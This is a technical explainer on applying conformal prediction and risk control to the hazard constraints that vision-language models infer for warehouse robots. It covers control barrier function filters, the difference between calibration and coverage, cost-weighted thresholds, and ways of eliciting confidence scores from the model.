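# Conformal prediction and calibrated uncertainty for robot constraints inferred by vision-language models

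## How a vision-language model's judgment becomes a robot constraint, and what conformal prediction adds

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Robotics researchers use VLMs to recognise hazards that distance sensors cannot detect. For example, a laser scanner detects a wet-floor sign only as a thin obstacle, but a VLM can often recognise it as a warning about the surrounding floor. Software can then turn the VLM's answer into a constraint, which is a condition the robot must satisfy. In a warehouse, this is usually a region the robot must stay out of. A controller called a safety filter enforces the constraint, changing the robot's intended command as little as possible.

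The VLM's answer is the weak point because it sometimes omits a real hazard or includes one that does not exist. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error rate on the output of a model whose inner workings nobody can verify, without changing the model. It uses labelled cases to measure how badly the model's answers tend to fit the truth, then replaces each single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the most common version, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

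### From an image to a filtered command

Suppose a wheeled robot carries boxes through a warehouse, using a colour camera that also measures depth and a planner that sends it along the shortest path to the loading dock. It turns into an aisle and records one image, showing a concrete floor, shelving, and a wet-floor sign four metres ahead. The planned path passes half a metre to the left of the sign.

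*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that uses a VLM to identify safe and unsafe regions for a robot. The VLM receives an image with fixed instructions and returns a short structured list of object types, each paired with a spatial relation. For example, it lists "on the floor" as safe and "around the wet-floor sign" as unsafe. The relation matters as much as the object. A forklift is also paired with "around" because heavy machinery moves unpredictably, while a row of traffic cones is paired with "between" because the cones close off an area even where a robot could drive through the gaps.

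Grounding turns these words into regions of the robot's map. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the sign. For "around", software widens that patch. For "between", it draws the smallest convex outline that encloses all the cones. It subtracts the unsafe pixels from the safe ones and uses the depth reading to place each pixel at a point in space. The points fall into a grid of floor cells 20 centimetres wide, and a cell counts as safe if at least half of its points are safe. The safe cells form the safe set $\mathcal{S}$. The patch around the sign, which the robot may not enter, is a keep-out region.

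The filter needs the safe set as a function. Let $x$ be the robot's state (its position and heading) and let $h(x)$ be the distance to the nearest edge of $\mathcal{S}$, positive inside the set and negative outside. The robot moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, $f$ describes how the state changes without any command, and $g$ describes how the command acts on it. The function $h$ is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state, some permitted command satisfies

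$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\;\ge\;-\kappa\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$, with $\nabla h$ the gradient of $h$. On the right, $\kappa$ is a strictly increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. (Control engineers usually write $\alpha$ for $\kappa$, but conformal prediction needs that letter.) The filter takes the planner's command $u_{\text{nom}}$ and solves a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared objective and linear conditions, for which fast solvers exist:

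$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{u}\;\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above.}$$

Ravichandran and colleagues set $\kappa(h)=0.25\,h$. When a robot drives straight at the keep-out region at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le 0.25\,h$. This limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second at 2 metres from the region, 0.1 metres per second at 0.4 metres, and zero at the edge. Motion parallel to the edge leaves $h$ unchanged, so the robot can still drive past the sign. If the robot starts inside $\mathcal{S}$ and the condition always holds, it stays inside.

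The last stage can use a method other than a CBF. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) start from spoken or typed instructions such as "do not go beneath tables" and have a language model fill in a template with the object, buffer distance and speed limits. They enforce the result by simulating many candidate trajectories and keeping the safest. This handles speed limits as easily as off-limits regions, but they concede that it does not formally guarantee that a safe command will still exist at the next step.

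### Where errors enter

A missed hazard is a real hazard that the system gave no constraint, or too small a one. A spurious constraint is one imposed where there is no hazard. Both can arise at any stage before the filter. The VLM can leave the sign off its list, or include it with the wrong relation, so that the robot avoids the plastic and drives through the water. It can also answer too late. The model in CORE took 4.1 seconds per image on average, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers about two metres in that time.

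Grounding adds its own failures. The segmentation model may not find the sign in the image, or depth noise may put the region in the wrong place. The vote within each cell can also go wrong, since a cell with six safe points and four unsafe ones passes as safe. In simulation, depth noise also produced phantom obstacles that blocked the robot from open floor.

None of this is reflected in the filter's mathematics, because $h$ measures distance to the edge of the *estimated* safe set. If the VLM omits the sign, the puddle lies inside $\mathcal{S}$, so the CBF condition and the safety guarantee still hold while the robot drives through the water. Ravichandran and colleagues explicitly assume that perception identifies an unsafe region before the robot enters it.

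Their simulations come close to a controlled test of this point, since they kept the filter the same and varied only the source of the constraints. They ran 60 trials per method, half of them with goals that would lead the robot into a hazard. The robot succeeded in 98.3% of trials with the true constraints and 95% with the VLM's. A filter given only physical obstacles completed every harmless task but prevented none of the violations. They attributed none of the failures, under any method, to enforcement. The 60 trials were 12 tasks repeated five times, so the absence of enforcement failures is weaker evidence than it would be from 60 different tasks, but the gap between the methods is too wide for the repetition to matter. In 30 trials on a physical robot, grounding caused more failures than the VLM's reasoning did.

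*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with hazards that develop over time, such as a loose ceiling fixture about to fall. A CBF filter with a planned braking manoeuvre kept a simulated four-legged robot collision-free in 43.3% of episodes when it used only objects' current positions, and in 99.3% with a VLM's forecasts of how the objects would move.

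### Calibrated confidence is not coverage

One remedy is to have the VLM state a probability for each constraint. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the constraints assigned 90% are correct. Calibration is useful, but it is an average over many cases, so a model can be calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the input fully determines whether an event happens, and the event happens for half of all inputs. A forecast of one half for every input is perfectly calibrated. In the warehouse, if one aisle in ten has a wet floor, a model that answers "10%" for every image is also calibrated.

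Even with a better model, calibrated confidence in each constraint does not determine the probability that all of them are right. Suppose the model lists five constraints for a scene, each with a calibrated confidence of 90%. The chance that all five are right is 59% if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 50% if they never coincide. The confidences also cover only the listed constraints. A sixth hazard that the VLM did not mention has no confidence attached to it, and that omission could hurt someone.

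Calibration is also hard to certify. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a model's confidence varies continuously, no finite sample can yield a useful upper bound on this error without assumptions about the data. Rounding the confidences to a few values makes such a bound possible but discards some information.

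Coverage is a claim about sets. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the true answer and $C(X)$ for the set of answers that the method cannot rule out, its prediction set. The target is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the engineer is willing to accept. Conformal prediction reaches this target without requiring the model's confidence to be calibrated.

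### Split conformal prediction, step by step

In this simplified example, each case is one image of one stretch of floor, and exactly one of four labels is correct: clear, wet, coned off, or forklift working area. The robot imposes a constraint for every hazard in the prediction set. If the set contains the correct label, at least the naming step has not missed a hazard.

The engineers first freeze the predictor, including the model version, the prompt, the image processing and the rule for computing scores. They do any tuning on data separate from the calibration data, because a model fits the data used to tune it better than it fits new data, and a threshold computed from the tuning data would be too low. This rule is easy to break by accident. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which someone picks whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration data, then calibrates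 it on the same data. The guarantee no longer holds. Choosing between two prompts this way would raise the same problem.

Next they gather $n$ fresh labelled cases, the calibration set, and compute for each a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the model's output fits the true answer. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. They sort the $n$ scores in increasing order and take as their threshold $\hat{q}$ the score in position

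$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image they compute the score that each possible answer would have if it were true, and they keep every answer whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

The proof relies on exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, as are random draws without replacement from a fixed stock of images. If the $n$ calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and the scoring rule was fixed beforehand, then their $n+1$ scores are also exchangeable. Without ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest calibration score, which serves as the threshold, is $k/(n+1)$, and $k$ is chosen to make this at least $1-\alpha$.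 The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold, so its coverage is also at least $1-\alpha$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents this argument for the case without ties. Tied scores can only raise the coverage, and without ties it exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

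*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that once the predictor is fixed, coverage depends on exchangeability and not on whether the model is correct. AVLM that is less accurate still gets the required coverage, but its sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are pure noise. The sets are then random selections of answers, just large enough to contain the truth at the required rate. Because only the ranks of the scores matter, inflating the model's confidence by the same increasing function everywhere doesn't change the sets.

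With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, since $100\times 0.9=90$, and without ties the coverage is exactly 90/100. If that score is 0.83, the prediction set contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. Suppose that for the image of the aisle, the model gives 0.58 to "clear", 0.31 to "wet", 0.06 to "coned off" and 0.05 to "forklift working area". Its best guess is "clear", but the prediction set also contains "wet", so the robot keeps away from the sign.

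The formula includes the "+1" because the new case takes up one of the ranks. With 100 calibration scores, using the 90th smallest would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, below the 90% target, so the formula uses the 91st.

With too few calibration cases, the threshold's position falls past the end of the list of scores. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $n=8$, the position is $9\times 0.9=8.1$, rounded up to 9, but there are only eight scores. The threshold is then infinite and the prediction set contains every answer. This happens whenever $n$ is below $1/\alpha-1$, which means fewer than 9 cases for a 10% error rate, fewer than 99 for 1%, and fewer than 999 for 0.1%. The guarantee still holds, because a set of all the answers contains the right one, but the robot would have to assume that every hazard, including wet floor, cones and forklifts, is present everywhere. Kim and colleagues, who calibrate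 predicted object positions rather than labels, treat the entire floor plane as unsafe when the threshold is infinite.

They also give an infinite score to any calibration case in which the VLM's output is missing or invalid. This is the right way to count such cases, but with 99 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.1$, ten unreadable replies are enough to make the conformal threshold, the 90th smallest score, infinite.

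In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, the full system avoided collision in 149 of 150 episodes, and the same system without the conformal margin did so in 148. This one-episode difference is no evidence that the margin helped. Nearly all of the collision avoidance came from the forecasts. Calibration added a probability statement about the predicted regions that holds however good or bad the forecasts are.

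### What marginal coverage guarantees

The rank argument establishes marginal coverage, where "marginal" means that the probability averages over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. This guarantee holds for any sample size, model and distribution of images, provided the cases are exchangeable. Moving the robot to a different warehouse may well violate that condition.

A team calibrates once, so its long-run coverage depends on the calibration set it happened to draw. If the cases are independent and the scores are continuous, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For 99 cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is three percentage points, so a team could easily end up with 85% coverage and not know it. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which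 typically puts the coverage between 88% and 92%.

The coverage rate also doesn't have to hold for each kind of scene. Suppose that nine images in ten show clear floor and one in ten shows a hazard. A procedure that always includes the truth for clear floor and never includes it for a hazard has 90% coverage, even though it misses every hazard. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual image without assumptions about the distribution. A method can guarantee coverage for each of a few groups chosen in advance if each group has enough calibration cases.

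The overall error rate can meet the target even if the robot is often wrong when it proceeds. The robot drives on unhindered only when the prediction set is the single answer "clear". Suppose this happens for 300 of 1,000 images, and the floor is wet in 90 of those 300. If the sets contain the truth for all the other images, the overall error rate is 9%, which is within the target, but the robot is wrong in 30% of the cases in which it proceeds. Kim and colleagues give the same warning about their own bound, which is not conditional on the scene or on the filter having accepted a prediction.

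All of this assumes that the correct answer is among the candidates. Calibration can correct for the warehouse robot's VLM giving "wet" too low a probability, but it cannot add a hazard missing from the candidates. An open floor hatch is not wet, coned off or a forklift area, so even an infinite threshold, which admits all four answers, would leave it out. Kim and colleagues limit their safety claim to a list of objects fixed in advance and treat detecting anything else as out of scope.

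## Deciding which errors to bound and what each one costs

Engineers have to decide what counts as a missed hazard before they can bound the rate of misses. Suppose the puddle around the wet-floor sign is a circle with a radius of one metre, and the system draws a keep-out region around the same centre with a radius of 80 centimetres. The robot can still enter a ring of water 20 centimetres wide. That ring is 36% of the puddle by area, but the error in distance is only the width of one cell in the map that Ravichandran and colleagues use.

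### What counts as an error

The shortfall matters only if the robot gets close to the edge of the region. The missing 20 centimetres do no harm if the planner already keeps the wheels 30 centimetres away, but a wheel can end up in the water if the robot may drive right up to the edge. A workable definition therefore fixes a tolerance in advance and counts a hazard as missed when any part of it extends outside the keep-out region by more than that tolerance.

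Spurious constraints need a tolerance too, since a region around a real hazard can be too large. The choice of tolerance can greatly change the measured error rate. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) tested a model that outlines polyps in medical images, counting how often the false part of the outline stayed within a given share of its area. The model met a 10% tolerance on 79% of images, a 1% tolerance on 16.5%, and a 0.1% tolerance on 0.5%.

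They then shrank the outlines until about 90% of images met the chosen tolerance. At the 1% tolerance, their better method kept only 53% of the outlined area on average, and most of what it removed was real polyp. If a robot shrank its keep-out regions this way, they would no longer cover some of the floor that is actually wet.

The error rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a robot records 1,000 scenes over 50 runs, 60 of the scenes contain a total of 100 hazards, and the system misses ten hazards, each in a different run. It has missed 10% of hazards, and it has made a miss in 17% of hazardous scenes, 1% of all scenes and 20% of runs. Counting over all scenes has the same weakness as marginal coverage, because a robot that imposed no constraints would have a miss in only 6% of them. For a VLM that answers one image at a time, the hazardous scene is usually the better unit.

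### The expected-cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate hazard is real, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of ignoring a real hazard, and $C_{\text{spurious}}$ the cost of a constraint where there is no hazard. Correct decisions cost nothing, because a detour around real water is part of the job. Imposing the constraint then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{spurious}}$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Imposing it is cheaper when

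$$p \;>\; \frac{C_{\text{spurious}}}{C_{\text{spurious}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a spurious constraint, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. At a ratio of 10 to 1 it is about 9%, and at 1,000 to 1 it is about 0.1%.

The rule depends on $p$ being calibrated. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites the general result that, if forecasts are calibrated, a user who wants the highest expected utility can do no better than act as if they were true. Suppose the VLM assigns a 0.5% probability of water to every dull patch on concrete, but 3% of these patches are wet. At 100 to 1, the rule leaves the constraint out. Over 1,000 such patches the robot drives through 30 puddles, a loss equal to 3,000 spurious constraints, whereas constraining every patch would have produced only 970.

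The opposite mistake does less harm. If the VLM's estimate is 3% and the true frequency is 0.5%, the robot imposes 995 needless constraints to avoid five misses, which would have caused a loss of 500. The net loss is 495, compared with 2,030 in the previous case. Small probabilities are also hard to check. If the engineers label 100 of the dull patches and the true frequency is 3%, there is about one chance in five that they find at most one wet patch, which would fit a frequency of 0.5% just as well.

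### What a spurious constraint costs

It is easy to set $C_{\text{spurious}}$ too low, because the obvious effect of a spurious constraint is a few seconds of detour, but it can also block the route entirely. Feng and colleagues saw this often in simulations comparing their system with Safe-Lang, an earlier method that tends to mark too much of the scene as off-limits. On instructions such as "avoid rugs", Safe-Lang ran out of time in 9 of 20 runs (45%) because its enlarged regions blocked the way, compared with 1 of 20 (5%) for their system. To make the comparison, they had replaced Safe-Lang's original filter with their own. Despite its larger regions, Safe-Lang respected the instruction in only 70% of runs, while their system did so in all of them.

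A blocked robot usually stops. Ravichandran and colleagues rely on this, arguing that their filter always has a solution because a command of zero is always valid. Stopping does little harm in an empty aisle, but a robot stopped in a forklift lane or in front of a fire exit is a hazard. Feng and colleagues used static environments, so their timeouts don't reflect this danger.

Standing still can also violate the filter's condition. A spurious constraint can appear where the robot already is, which breaks Ravichandran and colleagues' assumption that perception identifies unsafe regions before the robot enters them. Suppose reflections lead the VLM to mark the floor on both sides of an aisle as unsafe, and each region extends 20 centimetres past the robot. If the filter treats the two regions as separate constraints, $h=-0.2$ for both. With $\kappa(h)=0.25\,h$, one constraint requires the robot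 to move left at 0.05 metres per second or faster, and the other requires it to move right at least as fast. No command satisfies both constraints, and standing still satisfies neither.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that multiple safety requirements and actuator limits can conflict, leaving a filter with a solution in only part of the state space. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) simulated several robots with shared safety constraints and found that their filters had no feasible command in roughly half of all control steps. A better division of responsibility between the robots cut this to 6.2% and reduced the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. These conflicts didn't come from a VLM's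 false alarms, so the figures can't be applied to the warehouse, but every spurious constraint gives the filter one more condition to satisfy.

Supervisors may also stop reading the robot's warnings. With a threshold near 1%, about 99 of every 100 borderline warnings are false, and someone who has cleared dozens of them may start clearing them unread. If the supervisor overrides a fraction $r$ of the real ones, imposing a constraint prevents only $1-r$ of the misses, and the threshold becomes

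$$\frac{C_{\text{spurious}}}{C_{\text{spurious}}+(1-r)\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

At 100 to 1 and $r=0.5$, it rises from 1% to about 2%. None of the experiments above measured $r$, so any estimate of this effect in a real warehouse is a guess.

Over-restriction is easy to test for. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a test that runs a robot arm twice in each scene with the same filter and constraint. In one run the controller drives the arm towards the forbidden object, and in the other towards a harmless object that it should be able to touch. A filter that avoids everything would prevent every collision with the forbidden object, but it would also stop the arm from touching the harmless one.

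### A ceiling on misses

Engineers can avoid weighting missed constraints against spurious ones by fixing the highest miss rate they will accept, then choosing the setting that produces the fewest spurious constraints within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson paradigm. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts it with cost-sensitive learning, which minimises a weighted sum of the two error types.

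Pricing errors works best when losses are frequent, modest and easy to express in money. A crushed box and a ten-minute delay both have a cost, and if a fleet makes thousands of decisions a day, its average cost per decision will be close to the expected cost. Prices can also vary between decisions. The expected-cost rule automatically requires a higher probability for a constraint that closes the only route to the loading dock than for one that adds two metres to the path.

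Assigning costs to errors works badly when a miss could injure someone. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that costs can be harder to interpret and choose than ceilings on error rates, especially with more than two classes. A warehouse manager can ask for a miss in at most 1% of hazardous scenes and check the result on labelled images. The manager would find it much harder to defend the claim that an injury is as bad as 40,000 detours, and no set of images could show that claim to be wrong.

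A conformal ceiling doesn't need calibrated probabilities either. If the VLM gives too many real hazards only 0.5%, the threshold drops to match.

Still, a ceiling on one error implies a judgment about how harmful it is relative to the other. Suppose a slightly lower threshold would prevent one more miss but add 200 spurious constraints. If the engineers leave the threshold where it is because they have already met their ceiling, they are treating one miss as less harmful than 200 spurious constraints. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to compute the misclassification costs that will produce the desired ceilings.

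According to Kiyani and colleagues, a risk-averse user should prefer prediction sets to probabilities. This user wants a level of utility that the outcome will reach with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and wants that level to be as high as possible on average. They prove that a well-designed prediction set contains all the information this user needs. If the user knows only that the set has marginal coverage, and $\alpha$ is below one half, the best policy against the worst possible data distribution is a max-min rule, which chooses the action whose worst outcome over all answers in the set is best.

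In the aisle with the wet-floor sign, the prediction set contained "clear" and "wet". If driving straight on is worth 10 when the floor is clear and 0 when it is wet, and going around is worth 8 either way, the worst outcomes are 0 and 8, so the robot goes around. Once "wet" is in the set, the 31% that the VLM gave it no longer affects the choice, which can be a weakness. The cut-off in that example was 17%, so if the VLM had given "wet" 16% and "clear" the rest, the robot would have driven straight on. With the errors weighted 100 to 1, the expected-cost rule would have sent it around at any probability above 1%, so a 10% error rate is far too lax for that weighting.

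The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the remaining outcomes are. The guaranteed level of utility would be the same whether the worst 10% of outcomes were wet wheels or injuries.

### Weighting misses by severity

A severity-weighted loss can count some missed hazards as worse than others, and engineers only have to compare misses with each other, not with detours. Each hazard gets a weight between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a forklift working area and 0.2 for a wet floor. The loss for a scene is the weight of the worst hazard missed. If the average loss is at most 0.01, the robot misses a forklift area in at most 1% of scenes. It misses at least one hazard in at most 5% of scenes, since every miss has a loss of at least 0.2.

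A ceiling on the average error allows more missed forklifts if fewer puddles are missed. Separate ceilings for each type of error prevent this, and the COVID-19 paper uses them to limit how often its classifier places patients in too mild a category. Separate ceilings require more data, since a 1% conformal ceiling for forklift areas alone needs at least 99 calibration scenes that contain such an area.

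Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, build severity into a controller that adjusts its safety margin as it runs. Their loss is

$$L = e\,(1+\beta c),$$

where $e$ is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the cost of any resulting violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how much severity counts. They prove that if the long-run average of $L$ is $\alpha$, violations occur at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time and their average cost is at most $\alpha/\beta$.

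In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, with $\alpha=0.1$, the weighting cut the violation rate from 5.98% to 1.53% and the average violation cost by 79%. But $L$ is never smaller than $e$, so the weighted method is also stricter overall for the same $\alpha$. The paper's results suggest that this strictness could explain the gain, because the unweighted method with $\alpha=0.01$ had fewer violations (0.89%), a lower violation cost and a slightly better task score than the weighted method with $\alpha=0.1$.

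### Bounding both errors at once

Putting one bound on the combined loss from misses and spurious constraints is harder than bounding each separately, because the total can rise as the robot imposes more constraints. Suppose a scene contains coned-off floor and a puddle, and the VLM ranks four candidates from most to least likely: the cones, a shadow, the puddle and a reflection. A miss has a loss of 100 and a spurious constraint has a loss of 1. As the robot goes from imposing no constraints to imposing all four in that order, the total loss goes from 200 to 100, 101, 1 and 2, rising when the robot adds the shadow and again when it adds the reflection.

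The share of imposed constraints that are spurious can also rise or fall as constraints are added, because each new one changes the denominator. Mossina and Friedrich avoid this problem by always dividing the false area by the area of the original outline.

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from coverage to average losses. The standard version requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter. It picks the least strict setting at which the average loss on the calibration cases, plus an allowance for the unseen case, is at most $\alpha$. The allowance makes this setting at least as strict as the one the engineers would choose if they also had the unseen case, so its loss is no higher, which is enough to prove the bound on expected loss. If the loss can rise with strictness, the procedure may pick a setting whose calibration loss was low only by chance.

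Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analyse an example of this in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. Suppose the target is 10%, 100 settings have a true loss of 15%, and a final setting has no loss. With 100 calibration cases, each bad setting has about a 5.5% chance of appearing to meet the target. If their results are independent, at least one almost certainly will, and the procedure will choose one that does.

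More calibration data tightens the guarantee, but slowly. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that with 100 settings and a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss exceeds the target by at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points for 10,000, provided the strictest setting meets the target on average. An excess of 1.8 points might be acceptable for a 10% target, but both bounds are too loose for a 1% target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead bounds the excess by how much the loss changes when the selection procedure gains or loses one case. This gives a tighter guarantee when the choice of setting is stable.

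*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles the general case by testing each setting in a finite list separately. For each setting, the hypothesis is that its true average loss is above $\alpha$. The method computes a p-value, which bounds the chance of calibration results at least this good if the hypothesis were true. It then rejects hypotheses with a procedure that keeps the chance of even one false rejection below a chosen $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting whose hypothesis is rejected has an average loss of at most $\alpha$, so the engineers can choose any of them, even if they use the same calibration data to decide.

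Suppose a scene counts as a failure if the robot misses a hazard or if spurious constraints block every route to its goal. The engineers want at most 5% failures, set $\delta=10\%$, and collect 200 independent scenes. If a setting's true failure rate were 5%, the chance of five or fewer failures would be 6.2%, and of six or fewer 12.4%, so a single setting passes with at most five failures. To test 20 settings, the engineers could give each one a twentieth of $\delta$ (the Bonferroni correction), but each setting could then have at most two failures and still pass.

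Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a less wasteful method when engineers have a good idea of which settings will do well. The engineers fix an order before looking at the calibration data, perhaps using separate tuning scenes, and test each setting in turn at the full 10% until one doesn't pass. Each setting can have up to five failures and still pass. A poor order doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can end the search early, and if the first setting doesn't pass, the method returns nothing.

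The same procedure can set separate limits on misses and blocked routes. It can also limit the error rate among only the scenes in which the robot proceeds, which marginal coverage does not bound. It requires independent calibration cases from a single distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. In return, a team that calibrates only once has at most a $\delta$ chance of drawing a calibration set for which these limits fail.

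## Getting a usable confidence score from the model

The examples so far used VLM probabilities, such as 0.58 for "clear" and 0.31 for "wet", without explaining how to get them. A VLM normally returns only text, so engineers have to derive a number from the text, from the probabilities behind it, or from the network's internal state. Conformal coverage doesn't depend on how good this number is, but a poor one makes the prediction sets larger, so the robot imposes more spurious constraints.

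### Token probabilities

A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Engineers can score the model's confidence that a floor is wet by asking "Is the floor around the sign wet? Answer yes or no" and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For several labels, they can letter the options A to D and rescale the four letters' probabilities to add up to one. Either method takes one query with a one-token answer. Both work less well for whole sentences, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the sentence gets longer.

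The method needs log-probabilities, the logarithms of these token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get them, but many vendors of closed models return only text. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 18 VLMs in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* and could get log-probabilities from only two commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. Google and Anthropic did not provide them.

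Token probabilities are often too high. GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.95 on a sample of 120 school science questions, but it answered only 71.5% of the full test set correctly. Conformal prediction uses only the ranks of the scores, so overconfidence alone does not harm it. But if the VLM is as confident in a wrong "clear" as in a right one, no threshold can separate them.

### What reasoning does to the token probability

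Many VLMs write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. This often makes the answers more accurate, but Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found in *The Cost of Reasoning* that it makes the token probability less reliable for identifying wrong answers.

Suppose the VLM writes "the sign is folded against the shelf, so the floor is probably dry" and then has to answer yes or no. It will almost certainly answer "no", whether or not the floor is dry, so the token probability measures how well the answer fits the reasoning. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model's confidence in "3 inches" rises as its reasoning converges on that figure.

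The effect is easier to see in symbols. For an image and question $x$, an answer $a$ and a piece of reasoning $r$,

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

The probability of the final token is $P(a\mid x,r)$, where $r$ is the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write. If most of the uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model writes, the token probability from a single sample misses it.

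Welch and colleagues ran the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without chain-of-thought on four datasets. They measured accuracy separately from how well each confidence score ranked right answers above wrong ones. With reasoning, the token-based scores did this less well, even where accuracy rose, and the drop was larger in a version of the model trained to reason. Three other models showed the same trend. Longer reasoning came with lower confidence on average, so length does not explain the effect.

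An engineer who wants to use token probabilities should therefore ask the model for only the answer letter and accept some loss of accuracy on questions that need several steps.

### Confidence in words or percent

The simplest approach is to ask the model how likely it is that the floor is wet. This works with any vendor's model and adds only a few tokens. Azad and colleagues used it for closed models, asking for a numerical likelihood for every option. They checked the method on GPT-4o mini, where they also had the true token probabilities. The rank correlation between the stated likelihoods and the token probabilities, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation, averaged 0.41 over five datasets. It ranged from 0.06 on the hardest dataset, which had ten options per question, to 0.71 on one with only 36 sampled questions.

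Stated likelihoods that differ from token probabilities aren't always worse. On the science questions, they averaged 0.72, much closer to the model's accuracy than the token average of 0.95. The benchmark's other results for this method may be unreliable, however. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each model's accuracy, coverage and set sizes are exactly the same on all six datasets, which is implausible because the datasets differ so much in difficulty.

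A model's stated confidence may also depend little on the analysis that precedes it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of that analysis and compared the confidence scores that a Qwen model gave for its own visual perception. The distribution of scores barely changed in roughly 64–73% of comparisons. Training the model to state better-calibrated confidence raised that share to 70–79%. The training method came from *VL-Calibration* (2026), which reviewed 1,000 answers and found that most confident errors were visual hallucinations, in which the model reported something that was not in the image. A VLM that mistakes a puddle for a shadow will probably also report high confidence in that answer.

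Coarse confidence scores cause a smaller problem. A model that rates its confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 10 can return only eleven values, so many answers tie at the conformal threshold. All the tied answers enter the prediction set, which makes it larger than necessary.

A variant of this method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the token probability of "yes" as the confidence score. This also needs log-probabilities, and Welch and colleagues had mixed results with it when the model reasoned first.

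### Agreement across repeated samples

Engineers can also ask the same question several times with random sampling switched on and count the answers. If seven of ten answers are "wet", the score for "wet" is 0.7. This method needs only the model's text output. It suits models that reason, because each sample contains its own reasoning and the share of "wet" answers estimates the whole sum $P(a\mid x)$. In experiments by Welch and colleagues, agreement across ten samples was reliable both with and without chain-of-thought.

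They measured the share of samples that matched the majority answer. A robot needs the share for each hazard, including one that appears in only a minority of samples, and ten samples give a poor estimate of a small share. If the VLM answers "wet" 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten samples will be "wet". With misses weighted 100 to 1, the expected-cost rule imposes a constraint at any probability above about 1%. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% answer at least once.

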